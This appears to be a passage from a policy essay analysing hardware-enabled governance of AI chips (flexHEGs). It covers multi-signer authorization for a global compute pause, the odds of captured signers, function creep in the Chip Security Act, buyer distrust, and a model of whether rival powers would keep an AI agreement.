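*International Security Applications* describes a system in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing. The flexHEG researchers don't expect blocs to use this veto regularly, but they do expect it to give states that are behind in AI "leverage to negotiate" for a slowdown or a share of the technology. They compare it to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which rival states deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. But a state could use the same veto to back any demand, such as safety tests one year and lower tariffs the next.

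A state that had found a way around the mechanism would lose almost nothing by making the threat. The researchers warn that it could refuse to sign updates for everyone else's chips while its own kept working. Even without hacking, a state could keep much of its computing during a shutdown if it had many older chips, or new ones built without the mechanism.

They propose letting a majority of signers extend the current permission when the full group can't agree, so that no single signer can hold the system "hostage". But with three signers, two could collude against the third. They also propose a baseline of computing that the chips would always allow, such as work on small clusters or with AI models already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep running an approved model during a dispute. They admit that this baseline would be very hard to build into early versions.

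A small state might also get only one good chance to use its leverage. If it stopped the world's chips to win a trade concession, other governments could sanction it, replace the signer or order chipmakers to issue an update that removed the check. That would discourage petty demands, but it would do less to deter a government that believed its survival was at stake.

### The odds of a captured signer

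Simple arithmetic shows how much the number of required signatures matters. A signer is "captured" if it does what an outside party tells it to. Suppose each of the three signers has a 5% chance of being captured in a given year, a figure chosen for illustration and not based on evidence. Honest signers sign in normal times and refuse during a justified pause. The system fails if it stops chips that should be running or lets chips run during a justified pause.

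If all three signatures are required, one captured signer can cause a wrongful shutdown by refusing to sign. If each signer independently has a 5% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. To override a justified pause, someone would need to capture all three and make them sign. The chance that all three are captured is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

If any two signatures are enough, both failures require at least two captured signers. The chance of that in a given year is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Over ten years, the chance that captured signers could cause a wrongful shutdown at least once is about 79% if all three signatures are required and 7% if any two are enough.

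These figures assume that capturing one signer doesn't make it easier to capture the others. If a state that captures one signer always captures all three, the chance of either failure is 5% under both rules. The table also includes a case in between, where each signer still has a 5% risk but half of that risk comes from a single event that captures all three.

| How capture happens | Wrongful shutdown, three required | Pause overridden, three required | Either failure, two required |
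|---|---|---|---|
| Each signer separately | 14.3% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Half the risk shared | 9.8% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| All three together | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If half of each signer's risk is shared with the others, an overridden pause becomes about 200 times as likely under the three-signature rule. The signers' independence can therefore matter more than how many of them have to sign.

Independence would be hard to achieve because international bodies need bank accounts, payment cards, software and staff who can travel. Washington has already used the dollar against the International Criminal Court. If all three signers depended on dollars, Washington could press them all at once. A signer based in China, with its money in Chinese banks, would be harder for Washington to pressure but easier for Beijing. Still, one government is unlikely to capture two signers that answer to rival governments.

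Buterin's choice of three required signatures makes sense if failing to pause is much worse than pausing by mistake. A wrongful shutdown is obvious, and the signers can end it by signing again. If a pause were needed to prevent a catastrophe, overriding it might do irreversible damage. Someone more worried about blackmail would prefer to require only two signatures.

Based on these numbers, a different rule looks better for individual licences, with any one of three signatures enough to run a chip. Someone would then have to capture all three signers to wrongly exclude a user, which has a 0.01% chance of happening if the signers are independent. However, there is a 14.3% chance that a captured signer could license a dangerous user.

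A thief with copies of the required keys could forge licences to keep chips running during a pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues list forged licences as a major enforcement risk. Unlike capture, though, theft could not cause a shutdown, because the real signers could still sign.

### How a shared signature could become selective

During a pause, the signers could secretly give a valid signature to a favoured data centre, which could use it on all of its chips. Buterin suggests making chips require proof that the signature was published on a public ledger, which would largely prevent this. Confirming afterwards that nobody had made a secret signature would be much harder, because Petrie and Aarne explain that it would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. *International Security Applications* therefore suggests keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers everything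 it signs and cannot produce two conflicting permissions.

The easiest way to protect a favoured user is to give it chips that don't need a signature. Vipra argues that if the United States imposed hardware controls on everyone else, other countries could not verify that it wasn't making unmonitored chips for itself. Random inspections would help only in known data centres. Current American proposals already treat domestic chips differently. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add a version of the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, doesn't direct officials to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States. It also lets them require different security mechanisms "by geographical region and by party". The domestic exemption makes sense in a bill meant to detect smuggling, but a global pause could not work with the same exemption.

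Petrie and Aarne note that an update can change how the chip accepts later updates. Whoever controlled a single update could therefore replace three signers with one, or replace the shared signature with individual licences. Petrie's earlier design was meant to add licensing to existing chips through an update. Today chipmakers sign their own firmware, and most of the leading ones are American companies that must obey American law.

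The obvious safeguard is to require the same three signatures for updates as for permission to run. A stricter one is a "ratchet", which only allows changes that make the rules more permissive. This would stop anyone from adding individual licences later, but it would also stop the signers from fixing a security hole that let people evade the rules, so the first version would have to be nearly perfect.

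A rule can apply to every chip and still hurt mainly one country. *International Security Applications* gives the example of states voting together to slow down a type of chip or AI model that mostly one rival uses. Giving each major state a veto would prevent this, but it would also slow decisions and weaken the rules. Location locks, which would let chips run only near approved servers, are another example. Whoever owned the servers could shut off a region, though not a single device. That would be precise enough for many sanctions, which often target whole countries.

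Vipra calls the extension of a tool beyond its original purpose "function creep", and gives the example of police who adopt facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. The use of SWIFT's records changed in a similar way after 2001. Huizenga's text also leaves room for such a change. It requires the Commerce Department to study further chip security mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and lets the department require them later. Like the original bill, it has a clause on kill switches that doesn't forbid them.

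Additions can come from people with good intentions. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants to require officials to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, partly because the records could help verify a future AI treaty. The flexHEG researchers consider that a government might claim some chips had gone missing when it had really moved them to a secret data centre. Licensing each chip individually would solve this, because the signers could refuse to license the missing chips and reassure other states. But the signers could then also refuse to license chips that weren't missing.

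To keep the system from being used for new purposes, the researchers propose limiting it to genuine threats to international security and writing that limit into national laws or even constitutions. The terrorism limit on SWIFT data suggests that such rules can hold when outsiders check each use, while expiry dates have been much less effective. But a legal limit is weakest in an emergency, when the government that wants an exception also decides whether an emergency exists. It would be safer to build chips that cannot process an individual refusal.

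Petrie and colleagues expect American export controls and demand for better protection of AI models to drive much of the early development of flexHEGs, with international control coming later. If so, one government would control the first chips with flexHEGs, and the controls might already include individual licences. Moving to international control would then require that government to give up the power to authorize chips selectively, which is harder than never creating that power.

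### Would anyone buy the chips?

Customers may avoid a chip before anyone misuses the power to shut it down. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warned that individual licences would make foreign users fear a unilateral American shutdown and make American chips less competitive. Nvidia worries even about milder measures such as location tracking. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the company sees location tracking and backdoors as the same problem, because both could reduce its market share by losing the trust of overseas customers. Nvidia also argues that kill switches create "single points of failure", an objection that would also apply to a shared signature.

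CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that location software could not slow a chip or turn it off, even one moved to another country. That is technically right, but buyers must also consider what a later update or law might add. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that a badly designed policy could end up "eroding the very trust that underpins U.S. dominance" in chips.

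How much distrust matters depends on what else customers can buy. Kellerman reports that the EU wants to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030 but is on course for only 11.7%. European companies might dislike American keys but have no good alternative for years. Chinese companies can turn to Huawei, and Vipra expects American controls to encourage more Chinese production. Kellerman points out that if China builds its own alternatives to Nvidia, any power the United States gained from tracking chips would fade.

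Governments can also give people incentives to accept the mechanism. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would consider whether to relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms, so a buyer in a restricted country might accept tracking in return for better chips. The department could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much. Such a waiver might protect Nvidia's sales, but it would be a serious problem for a global pause, which needs the mechanism most where competitors selling chips without it are strongest.

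A pause would benefit buyers who had chosen chips without the authorization mechanism. If those buyers had a fifth of the world's AI computing, the signers could cut the total by at most 80%, less than the 90% to 99% Buterin wants to be able to cut. Those buyers would have all the large-scale AI computing until the pause ended. Chips without the mechanism would therefore become more valuable as people took the possibility of a shutdown more seriously.

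Small states have their own reason to hesitate, because the largest powers would probably choose the signers. *International Security Applications* suggests letting small states act together as one signer. This would give them a say, but with three required signatures, it would also add another party that could block authorization for everyone.

The same paper models whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement on AI. It assigns a value of 1 to staying in the agreement and 0 to losing a race or suffering a catastrophe. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. The expected value of breaking the agreement first is then 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) times that power's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. This is higher than the value of staying only if that chance is above 74%.

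The model leaves out harm from misuse of the keys. If a power expected misuse to lower the value of staying in the agreement from 1 to 0.8, breaking it would be worthwhile at a 59% chance of winning. The researchers think rapid detection could keep the first defector's chance close to 50%, so the agreement might still hold. But the two powers would need much more confidence in their ability to detect cheating than if neither feared misuse.
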